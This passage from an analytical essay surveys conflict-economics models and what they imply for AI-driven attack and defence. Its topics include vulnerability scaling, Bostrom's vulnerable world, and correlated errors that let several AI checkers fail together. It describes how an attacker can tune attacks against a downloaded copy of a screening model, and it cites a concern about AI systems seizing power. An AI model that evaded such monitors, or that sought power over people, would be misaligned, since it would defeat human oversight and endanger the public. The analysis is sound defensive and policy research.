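As *N* grows, the fraction spent on fighting approaches *m* but never exceeds it, so with *m* = 0.5, a billion parties would spend 50% on fighting, compared with 47% for ten. Incomes in the table fall mostly because more parties are dividing the same 100 units. If every newcomer brought 50 units, income would fall from 33.3 with two parties to 26.3 with ten, and would never drop below 25. People who get access to AI do bring their own resources, so Wroe's billions of players wouldn't be enough to upset this particular balance. But the balance would be a poor outcome, even if stable, because about half of all resources would go to fighting.

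### Why the poor fight harder

Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* works through an earlier model by Hirshleifer, in which two parties fight over what they produce but keep their original resources whatever happens. With *m* = 1, each party spends a quarter of their combined resources on fighting, provided neither is more than three times as rich as the other. If one has 100 units and the other 60, each spends 40 on fighting. Together they produce 80 units and each gets 40, although the poorer party spent two thirds of its resources on fighting and the richer only 40%.

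In what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power, the poorer party has less to gain from honest production, so it specialises in taking what the richer one makes. He mentioned poor nomads who preyed on wealthy cities, and ransomware gangs behave in much the same way. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's plan to give defenders more computing power than criminals, because a hospital may own far more computers than a gang but use nearly all of them to treat patients.

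When one party is more than three times as rich as the other, the poorer one spends everything it has on fighting and still ends up with less income. If the richer party has 400 units and the poorer one has 40, the richer party does best by spending about 93 on fighting. The poorer one spends all 40 and gets 30% of the output. It started with a tenth of the richer party's resources but ends up with about 43% of its income.

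The ratio formula also rules out complete disarmament, because a party that makes no effort loses everything to anyone who makes any effort. Real defences, such as a good lock on a house, can protect an owner who never fights. Caruso describes a 1992 model by Stergios Skaperdas in which neither party arms. This requires a formula that leaves an unarmed party some chance of winning, weapons that add little to that chance, and parties that are about equally productive. Denial could bring about the first two conditions if ordinary software came with good protection built in.

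### What AI might do to decisiveness

A flaw in a widely used program exists on every machine that runs it. If an attacker's AI finds the flaw a day before the defenders' AI does, that small lead could give the attacker millions of machines, so the contest is very decisive. Automation may push *m* up further, because an attack that runs from start to finish in minutes leaves the victim no time to make up for a slow start. It also matters whether the attacker can use what he steals in the next attack. Stolen computing power, model weights and ransom money are useful for that, but stolen medical records are much less useful unless somebody pays for them.

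Decisiveness is lower when organisations run different software, because an attacker has to start again with each of them. Offline backups limit what he gains when he succeeds. Defenders can also fix the flaws that a small search turns up, after which doubling the attacker's search may reveal only a few more. Physical work slows attacks too, since an AI can design a weapon quickly but somebody still has to build it.

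The three-month lag of open-weight models measures the size of a lead, while decisiveness, *m*, determines how much that lead is worth. Zuckerberg's remark that two months can be incredibly valuable therefore amounts to a claim that *m* is high, which would make a balance among many holders harder to sustain.

Some models make the outcome depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of the ratio. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* uses a model of this kind, which can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war. In the model, advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict and, less often, a reason for it to end. This gives some support to Wroe's worry about the transition, though the paper is about military conflict in general, not AI.

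### Hiring a protector

Hirshleifer accepted that everyone would gain by agreeing not to fight, but he thought that nobody could enforce the agreement under anarchy. Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, replied that the parties can enforce it themselves. Fighting uses up resources, so they have a reason to take their quarrels to an arbitrator. Each party can deposit a bond in advance, which he forfeits if he ignores the ruling, or everyone else can refuse to deal with anyone who ignores it. Dowd describes a medieval fish merchant who sold herring mixed with rotten fish and compensated for the loss because the other merchants would otherwise have stopped trading with him.

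Dowd agreed with Hirshleifer that violent anarchy is fragile, but thought people could move from it to a peaceful anarchy without setting up a ruler. His remedy, shunning, works on people who can be identified and want to keep trading. An anonymous intruder who never meant to trade with his victims loses nothing when they shun him.

People without a state could also pay specialists to protect them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that competition between protection agencies would lead to one dominant agency or system without anyone planning it. Suppose clients of two agencies quarrel and each agency backs its own client. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, people move or change agencies until each agency has a territory to itself. If they are evenly matched, they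 tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court. In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system.

Nozick's reasoning relies on the fact that protection, unlike bread, is less useful when a competitor's is stronger. A guard isn't much use if the neighbour's guard can always beat him. Customers therefore want the strongest agency, and their fees make it stronger.

The economist David Friedman had defended the opposite conclusion a year earlier, in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973). He argued that each pair of agencies would agree in advance on a private court to hear disputes between their clients, because an agency that fights wars has to charge more than one that goes to court. Different pairs could choose different courts, so no common system would be needed. Friedman admitted that two or three agencies might conspire to become a government, but argued that if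 there were ten thousand, customers could hire some of them for protection against the rest. He expected many agencies because, judging by the record of existing police forces, he thought protection works best on a small scale. He later offered medieval Iceland as an example of private law enforcement.

Nozick and Friedman disagree mainly about economies of scale, and frontier AI looks closer to Nozick's case. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, and a company that sees more attacks can learn to stop more of them, which attracts more customers. Open weights support Friedman's case because a small security firm can run the same downloaded model as a large one, but his ten thousand agencies would still mostly depend on the few organisations that make the models.

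Protectors can also become a danger. Benson (1999), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance*, points out that some people are better at violence than at trade, and that they can also develop rules and institutions, to organise extortion. A company that knows every weakness in its customers' computers could profit from extortion.

### Who pays for the fence

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) models a population in which each player starts with the same resources and can consume them, plant corn, buy guns or contribute to shared security that protects everyone's property. Guns help a player keep his own corn and steal other people's. Shared security also helps him keep his corn, but it makes stealing harder for everyone, including him. When all the players choose at the same time, nobody contributes to security.

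A king can solve this by taxing everyone. He can end the conflict completely if there is enough corn to make it worthwhile, but he may then take the surplus for himself. The players can do without a king if they commit resources to security before deciding how much to spend on guns. Each then has a reason to contribute, because he knows that stronger security will make the others less inclined to fight. Some free riding remains, and as the population grows, property must be more valuable before such an agreement can protect it.

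Boyce and Bruner compare this with the California gold rush, where miners helped one another against claim jumpers until tens of thousands of newcomers arrived and the arrangement collapsed. So the number of parties matters once protection has to be shared, although it hardly affected the fraction spent on fighting in Hirshleifer's model. The order of decisions also matters. AI companies that pledged money for fixing public software before releasing a model would be in a better position than ones that waited to see who else paid.

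### Coalitions that hold together

Agencies or companies could also join forces against any of them that became dangerous. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, is about which coalitions last when nobody can make a binding promise. In its basic case, any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else. The group's members may then turn on one another under the same rule, and everyone knows this before joining.

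Suppose three companies have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel its partner. The weaker one expects this and refuses to join, so all three stay.

If a fourth company with power 10 joins, the other three expel it. Together they have 12 of the total power of 22, which is more than half, and they know they would be safe with one another afterwards. The strongest company can't save itself by finding allies, because in any smaller coalition with enough power to win, it would have more than half of the power and would then expel its partners.

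This result supports the hope that several laboratories could restrain a leader, but it depends on the exact numbers. If the company with power 5 improves its AI and reaches 8, it outweighs the other two coalition members combined. The three are then no longer safe with one another, and their alliance against the leader no longer serves its purpose. A coalition can therefore break up because one member grows stronger, even if the leader does nothing.

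Free riding weakens alliances too, because a member can benefit from a victory without doing much of the fighting. Garfinkel (2002) included this problem in a model of alliances that form during a conflict. Members may also be rivals. In *Production Conflict Models*, each party divides its resources between producing, fighting other groups and fighting within its own group. AI companies that share warnings about an intruder are in a similar position, since they also compete for customers.

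Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about large populations. In his model, families or social groups build up power over time and use it to win disputes over resources. Close rivals push one another to keep up, but those who fall far behind see less point in trying, so the gap widens. Competition between close rivals can preserve equality in a small society, but past some population size equality always becomes unstable, and only a strong dictatorship or a sufficiently narrow oligarchy lasts.

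Papazyan's main assumptions are that building power faster takes disproportionately more resources and that the chance of winning depends on the difference in power. If it depended on the ratio instead, 200 against 100 would be the same contest as 2 against 1, but under his formula it is far more lopsided. The algebra alone is not enough to tell which formula better describes a conflict between AI systems. Papazyan also describes competition that nobody restrains, so his result is a stronger argument against having no state at all than against Howard's proposal, which keeps the courts and the police.

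### Why the middle is worst

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that making attack easier does not always leave everyone worse off. In their model, two identical states choose how heavily to arm, see each other's arms and then decide whether to attack. Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, lowest when neither attack nor defence has one, and somewhat higher again when attack has a large advantage.

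Let *b* stand for the advantage of attack. (The paper uses the letter *m*, but this isn't Hirshleifer's decisiveness.) A defender needs *b* times the attacker's arms for an even chance of winning, so a *b* of 3 favors the attacker and a *b* of 1/3 favors the defender. If *b* is very low, a few weapons deter an attack and both states can spend their money on other things. As *b* rises, they have to arm more heavily to keep the peace. Eventually this costs so much that a state would rather gamble on one war that ends the rivalry for good.

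States arm most heavily when *b* is close to 1, because extra arms matter most there. If the two states are equally armed, a 1% increase in one state's arms then raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points, compared with only about 0.09 points when either attack or defence has a nine-to-one advantage and it matters much more who strikes first.

Wars get shorter as attack becomes easier. In the model a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*b* + 1). The expected number of operations is eleven when *b* is 1/10, two when *b* is 1 and only 1.1 when *b* is 10. (The paper's final formula for the cost of war has this fraction upside down, though the discussion around it follows the correct version. The U shape also appears in a simpler version where the cost of war is fixed.)

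Outcomes improve on the right-hand side of the U partly because one state destroys the other, rules everything and no longer needs an army. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until siege cannon and professional armies allowed one ruler to conquer the rest. That may have been good for the Japanese, but it doesn't support a distributed balance of power, since the gain comes from ending that balance. Only the left-hand side of the U, where defence takes few resources, has both peace and several independent powers.

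Even when attacking is easy, neither state attacks if war is so destructive that even a state certain to win would lose more than it gained. Bressler and colleagues call this a Pyrrhic victory and think nuclear weapons may have made it the normal case for much of the world. They also warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of slaughter, as Germany's did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. They add that a bad regime is harder to remove once it has conquered everyone.

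### From two states to many small actors

With only two states, the winner of a war has no enemies left. A party with ten equal rivals would have to win ten wars in a row, which at even odds has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Even then, new rivals might appear. When the police break up one criminal gang, for example, its customers and some of its members may move to another. If there are many rivals and new ones keep appearing, easy attack could bring frequent wars without the final peace that offsets them in the two-state model.

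Bressler and colleagues deliberately leave out balancing, in which weaker states join together against a strong one, and bandwagoning, in which they side with it. Either could change the result. A state that expects others to defend it can arm less, but a state that wins a costly war may be vulnerable to a third state that stayed out.

The two states are also identical, so each knows how much it takes to deter the other. A town facing a million strangers has to deter the most reckless of them, and it may be unable to threaten enough retaliation to do so. Most small attackers also don't want to conquer anything. A ransomware gang, for example, attacks a hospital to extort money.

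The advantage of strong defence should carry over from two states to many actors better than the rest of the curve does, because blocking an attack doesn't depend on knowing who the attackers are. This fits Buterin's plan to build defences first. But it requires a defence that works against a small attacker who strikes without warning, and a model of two states with visible armies is no evidence that such a defence exists.

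### Fearless, hidden and purely destructive attackers

In all these models, the parties want to keep what they have. Hirshleifer's fighters stop adding effort when it would lose them more than it gains, and the prospect of a Pyrrhic victory deters a state only because the state cares about its losses. An attacker who expects to die has no such reason to stop. His resources still limit him, though, so a defender can try to keep him from getting dangerous materials.

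The models also assume that everyone can see who is fighting. The two states observe each other's arms before they decide, the companies in Acemoglu and his co-authors' model know exactly how powerful each of them is, and Dowd's merchants know who sold the bad herring. If an attacker can hide, his neighbours don't know whom to deter, expel or stop trading with. They may even punish the wrong party and start a conflict nobody wanted.

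In the basic contest models, fighting divides the prize without destroying any of it, so the only waste is what the parties could have produced instead of fighting. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo (2017) let fighting destroy part of the prize, and in their model guarding a settlement can take more arms than fighting. But each party still wants the prize for itself, whereas someone who releases an engineered virus isn't trying to win a larger share of anything.

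When any one party can destroy the whole stock, adding parties makes its destruction more likely. If each of 1,000 parties has a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of destroying it, by malice or by accident, the stock has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. With a million such parties, it would almost certainly be gone within the first year. In Hirshleifer's formula, the same increase in numbers would hardly change the fraction spent on fighting.

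## Models of attack and defence among many actors

The contest models represent a party's fighting effort as a single number, and a bigger number wins a bigger share. Breaking into a computer is different because the attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the two sides look for flaws in the same places. Models built around such flaws give more hopeful results for some kinds of attack and much bleaker results for others.

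### Why extra effort helps attackers first

If attackers and defenders both double their spending, the two increases might seem to cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that they often don't. (Ben Garfinkel isn't the Garfinkel who modelled alliances, but Dafoe also worked on the U-shaped model of two states.)

In their model of computer attacks, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker puts effort *A* into looking for them and the defender puts in *D*, where each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker has an average of *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. With ten flaws, that average is 0.9 if both sides put in 1 unit, 2.5 if both put in 5, and zero if both put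 in 10.

A victim cares more about whether the attacker has any usable flaw. Suppose each side finds each of the ten flaws with probability *p*, independently of the other side. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

| Chance *p* that a side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker holds a flaw the defender missed |
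|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

When attacker and defender each find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds is still unpatched. When both find almost every flaw, the defender has already patched most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The formula gives the same answer for 0.95 as for 0.05, so if AI raised both sides from finding 5% of flaws to finding 95%, defenders would be much more exposed along the way and end up exactly where they started. They would gain only from improvement beyond 95%.

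Armies show the same pattern. In a simple example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at each crossing, and the attacker can fill two crossings and get 1.2 units through. If each side has five, the defender has 0.5 at each crossing and no attackers get through.

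In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), the same two writers applied this to AI tools that search for flaws, which in effect add to both sides' effort. They expected that attackers might benefit first, but cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought it would eventually be feasible to find and patch every flaw in a piece of software. In 2019 people still found flaws that automated tools could not. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the security firm AISLE, reports that by July 2026 the firm had listed 287 flaws its AI analyser found in 78 projects, some of which had been through years of expert review. So *p* has clearly risen, but only records of real break-ins can show whether software has passed the top of the curve.

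Two of the model's assumptions favour the defender. The first is that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, programmers add them all the time, and AI now helps them write code faster. The second is that a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. This is nearly true for a service running on its maker's own computers, but false for a clinic that last updated its machines three years ago.

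### Many searchers on each side

The model has one attacker and one defender, but it extends easily to many. Suppose every searcher finds each flaw with probability 0.05 and the defenders share what they find, so a flaw stays open only if every defender misses it.

| Searchers on each side | Chance that some attacker holds a flaw every defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 6% |

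A hundred weak searchers who pool their results can match one excellent searcher. Defenders do better still if they also outnumber attackers, as Howard's honest majority does. With 1,000 defenders and ten attackers, the chance that any flaw escapes all the defenders is so small that the attackers' skill hardly matters. This is probably the best formal support for a distributed balance, because the majority gains protection from its numbers without anybody being in charge.

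Adding defenders helps only if they search independently. If a hundred defenders run the same tool and it finds the same 5% of flaws, they find no more than one defender would, and a hundred attackers with varied tools would almost certainly get in.

When attackers and defenders share a tool, an attacker who searches with it mostly finds flaws that the defender has already patched. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that this overlap favours the defender. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds half of them on average. The attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw falls from 94% if the two sides' successes are independent to 22% if they have a correlation of 0.9. Open-weight models help defenders get this overlap, since defenders can run the same model that many attackers will run. They would need to run it many times because results vary, and attackers can still reduce the overlap by altering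 their copies.

### Missiles and pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that extra effort favours the defender in the end, assuming that full cover at any one point stops the attack there, that the defender can eventually cover every point, and that an attack that fails at every point fails altogether.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time. If ten missiles come, one gets through on average, and if a thousand come, a hundred do, even though the ship has fired a hundred times as many interceptors. Enough interceptors to fill the sky around the ship would keep it safe, but they would get in one another's way. The defender's position therefore keeps getting worse as both sides spend more.

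Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but the conditions look doubtful there too. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once somebody has written a patch, copying it costs almost nothing. Nobody has a list of all possible pathogens, and a vaccine against one of them has to be developed, manufactured and given to billions of people while the disease spreads. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about Buterin's programme because biological weapons seem to them much easier to build than to defend against. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

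But a defender can cover the routes by which pathogens reach people, rather than each pathogen separately, and there are far fewer routes than pathogens. If most of its buildings had Buterin's air filters, a society might get past the top of the curve against airborne diseases without knowing which ones to expect.

The remaining risk is also harder to accept in biology, where even a 9% chance that somebody can start an unstoppable pandemic would be intolerable.

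### Ten thousand people who could

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing forbidden things in private, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the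 death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people wouldn't make one, but among millions, some would have a grudge, a delusion, an extortion plan or simple curiosity. If a few hundred of them each destroyed a city, civilisation would be devastated, although none of them could have done it alone.

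The more harm one use of a weapon can do, the harder the weapon must be to make for the world to stay safe. Bostrom imagines a world where it takes five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

Some invented figures show why the number of people able to cause a catastrophe matters so much. If 10,000 people could cause one and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, there would be an average of 0.1 catastrophes a year and a 63% chance of at least one within a decade. To bring the rate down to 0.001 a year, defenders would have to stop 99% of attempts, which would still leave about a 10% chance of a catastrophe within a century. If AI raised the number of capable people to 100,000, defenders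 would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to keep the rate that low, and with a million they would have to stop 99.99%.

A 99.99% success rate may be achievable, because the fractions of attempts that independent checks let through multiply together. Suppose an attacker has to get past several checks, such as a model that refuses to help, a supplier who asks questions and a colleague who notices something odd, and that each stops half of all attempts. Seven such checks let through 1 attempt in 128, which is enough for 10,000 capable people. A hundred times as many people would require only seven more checks. So wide distribution could in principle add protection faster than it adds danger, provided that the checks are independent and that an attacker can't avoid them by working alone with a downloaded model.

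The weakest part of this arithmetic is the 1 in 100,000. If the true figure were 1 in 10 million, 10,000 capable people would produce 0.001 catastrophes a year even with no defence. Nobody knows the figure, partly because the people who have wanted to kill on that scale have mostly lacked the ability. It could also rise, since one successful attack may inspire others.

Bostrom sees little hope in giving up technology or changing everyone's motives, so he concentrates on preventive policing and global governance. He thinks that stopping the worst "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require real-time surveillance everywhere, which would amount to a central controller. For biology he also suggests a milder measure, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own DNA synthesis machine. This would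 control access to one dangerous material without restricting AI.

### Whether the balance has shifted before

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) opens with an invented argument in which one person fears that AI will let a lone lunatic destroy the world, and another answers that his good AI will take down the rogue one. Tabarrok thinks both expect too much change. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million, for criminals as well as everyone else, yet he sees little sign that the balance in computer security has moved much. Deaths in war also show no clear trend over several centuries, despite several revolutions in weaponry. One reason he gives is that attackers usually have to defend themselves later against the weapons they introduce, which gives them a strong reason to look for defences.

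Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance between attack and defence. When defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as happened in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead, where the long trend has favoured the strongest. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, and no four groups held anything like that share 100,000 years ago.

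His better point is that a temporary advantage can be enough to do permanent harm. A people wiped out by invaders gained nothing when the invaders' weapons later became ordinary. O'Keefe adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier, since no war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world and several in each century since have done so. A commenter explains the increase differently, saying that wars used to be local and now involve much of the planet at once. England's civil war killed about 4.5% of the country's population but added little to the worldwide death rate.

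O'Keefe writes about AI systems that might seize power from people, but some of his argument also applies to human attackers. He points out that an AI that poisoned the air might not need clean air, so it would have no reason to develop a defence. A person who intends to die in his own attack has no reason to either. Tabarrok's mechanism works on states and gangs that expect to survive, which covers most attackers but not the few Bostrom describes.

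*a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, a forum post, gives another reason for stability. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would spend a great deal to prevent it, so the more a new weapon threatens, the more people will pay to neutralise it. This fits Tabarrok's record, but that record shows outcomes after defenders had paid for protection, so losses may have stayed steady while spending on defence rose. The argument also holds only if an affordable defence exists and the defender learns of the danger before losing the carrier.

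O'Keefe also notes that an offence-defence balance usually applies to one pair of opponents, not to the whole world. An essay from The Course Correct illustrates why this matters with a country that builds a wall against an invading neighbour. A second neighbour has a contagious biological weapon but has never dared to use it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The wall removes that fear and leaves the country in more danger than before. The example is contrived, but attackers do switch targets. If a bank hardens its software, criminals may telephone its staff instead, so particular kinds of attack could change greatly while the total stays stable. For a distributed balance, the particular kinds matter more than the average, because one undefended route is enough to cause a catastrophe.

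### Who pays for protection

Even where defence works, someone has to provide it, and Boyce and Bruner's farmers showed how easily everyone can leave that to others. How bad this free riding gets depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer distinguished three ways they can combine in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and the economist Hal Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

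Protection may depend on total effort, as when many volunteers search the same code for flaws. It may depend on the weakest link, as on Hirshleifer's imagined island, where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall and the flood comes in at the lowest stretch. Or it may depend on the best defender, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit saves the city.

To compare how people behave in these cases, suppose 100 banks share a system whose failure would cost each of them 100 units. The chance of failure is e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the effort that counts, so each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If each unit of effort costs one unit of money, a bank that pays only to protect itself stops when a little more effort would save it less than that effort costs, which happens when the chance of failure reaches 1%.

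| Protection depends on | Failure chance if each bank decides alone | Failure chance that would be best for all |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1% | 0.01% |
| The weakest link | 1% at best | 1% |
| The best defender | 1% | 0.01% |

When security depends on the banks' total effort, they stop at a 1% risk because no bank counts the other 99 banks' losses. Together they stand to lose 10,000 units and would be willing to pay to reduce the risk to 0.01%. The same happens when security depends only on the best defender. All other effort is also wasted in that case, so every bank hopes that another will volunteer.

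Free riding disappears in the weakest-link case, because a bank that does less than the others lowers its own protection along with theirs. The danger is a participant with little to lose. A small supplier that would lose only 2 units from a failure will stop adding effort once the chance of failure is down to 50%, and the banks then have no reason to do more than the supplier does. A bank could fix this by paying the supplier to take more care. Cutting the chance of failure to 1% takes about 3.9 extra units of effort from the supplier and the same from each bank, while each bank's expected loss falls by 49 units.

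Varian found that adding people tends to make a system more reliable if it depends on total effort, since the newcomers may include someone who cares a great deal, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest link, since they may include someone who cares very little. An attacker looking for that careless person also has a simpler job than the defenders. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything.

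The claim that many AI owners will keep a few in check is best supported where defence depends on everyone's total effort. For example, every extra searcher helps find flaws in a widely used program. Inventing a vaccine is closer to the best-defender case, because a handful of well-funded laboratories with good AI could do nearly all the work and the other billions of users would add little. Installing patches across a company's network is a weakest-link task, so giving everybody AI helps only if the least careful people use it.

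Automatic updates are a way around the last problem. If a software maker can patch every customer's machine overnight, one good defender can protect all of them, including the careless ones. But customers then depend on the maker, which becomes something like a small central authority, and a bad update would reach all of them at once.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses a large number of AI agents built on the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity. They find that adding agents spreads out the risk that one of them makes a mistake of its own but does nothing about a fault in the shared model. In their economic model, separate firms spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far harm can spread from each firm to the others. They treat this as a case for regulation.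 Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper gives a reason to expect underspending but doesn't estimate how large it would be.

### Ten checkers or one

If ten checkers each miss 30% of attacks independently, all ten will miss about six attacks in a million. If they are copies of one model and always respond alike, all ten will miss 30% of attacks. The hopeful calculations in the last few pages, from the hundred weak searchers to the seven checks, all assume that failures are nearly independent.

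*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models people most want to use as checkers may therefore add the least when used together.

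Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a case very close to the example of the ten checkers. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. Each model was wrong on roughly 30% of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, so replacing varied people with varied models may reduce independence even if each model is as good as the person it replaces.

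The task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because "wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, which have clearer answers, and found that every model failed 17 of them (5.2%). That was about two and a half times what he predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, though the multiple is uncertain with only 17 cases.

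Testing checkers in pairs can't show how often they all fail together, even in principle. Suppose three checkers each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together exactly a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. All three fail together a quarter of the time if the number of failures on each attack is always odd, but never if it is always even. Pairwise tests would give the same results in both cases, so a company that relies on several models to catch attacks has to test them all on the same attacks.

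Buying models from different makers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both fooled as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In their tests of fifteen open-weight models, choosing the pair from different families lowered *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the rate at which both accepted the same false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models' judgements, the rate went up slightly. The formula makes this less surprising. If two checkers each miss 30%, the same drop in correlation takes their joint misses from 16.6% to 14.5%, whereas cutting each one's misses to 20% without any change in correlation takes them to 9.8%.

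The evidence on software flaws is mixed. Simecek and colleagues ran ten inexpensive models on code that contained 95 real flaws, telling each model which files to examine. In the runs where the models first prepared a short security briefing, 21 flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. If the models had missed flaws independently of one another, the expected number missed by all ten would have been about 0.03, based on their individual miss rates. Much of the overlap comes from the flaws themselves, since nine of the 11 were in C programs, where mistakes are harder to spot.

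Yet repeated runs of one model differed considerably. A single run found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs, so real copies do better than the ten identical checkers in the example. Using different models helped a little more. One run from each of the four best models found an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model. Twelve runs shared among three cheap models found 70, for about half the money. Variety looks less useful for repairing flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the models mostly patched the same real flaws, and few could patch one that the others couldn't.

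AISLE's own system had originally found the 11 flaws that all ten models missed. Many similar defenders can therefore overlook a flaw that one attacker with a better or different tool would find. If all the attackers use the same cheap models as the defenders, they will tend to miss the same flaws, which protects everyone, but one well-equipped attacker would be enough to end that protection.

These tests also use questions and flaws that nobody chose in order to fool the models, whereas a real attacker can choose his attacks for that purpose. If he learns which model screens a company's messages and can download it, he can try his attack on a private copy until it gets through. The same attack will then probably get through at every other company that uses the model. It no longer helps that the model misses only 30% of attacks, because those are the ones he sends.

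## Models of timing and growth: who gets capability first and who pulls ahead

The models of flaw-finding compare how much each side finds, and they assume that attackers and defenders get their tools at the same time. In practice, one side often gets them months earlier. Suppose a new AI model can find a flaw in every hospital's records system. If the hospitals get the model in March and a criminal gang gets it in June, the hospitals have three months to patch the flaw. If the gang gets it first, the hospitals may not learn of the flaw until the gang has used it and demanded a ransom. The numbers of honest and dishonest people are the same in both cases, so the balance also depends on timing, and on whether the leading side's advantage stays constant or grows.

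### Who waits longer for a withheld model

A company that withholds a dangerous model to delay attackers also delays defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models which group waits longer. Its sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the model's weights, buy access through a middleman, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a comparable foreign model. Its defenders include maintainers of public software and staff of small organisations, who often have to wait until somebody publishes a model they can use.

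Each side finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λS for adversaries and λD for defenders, and waits an average of one divided by that rate. In Commey's baseline, λS is 0.95 per year and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. The chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which after one year is 39% for an adversary and 50% for a defender.

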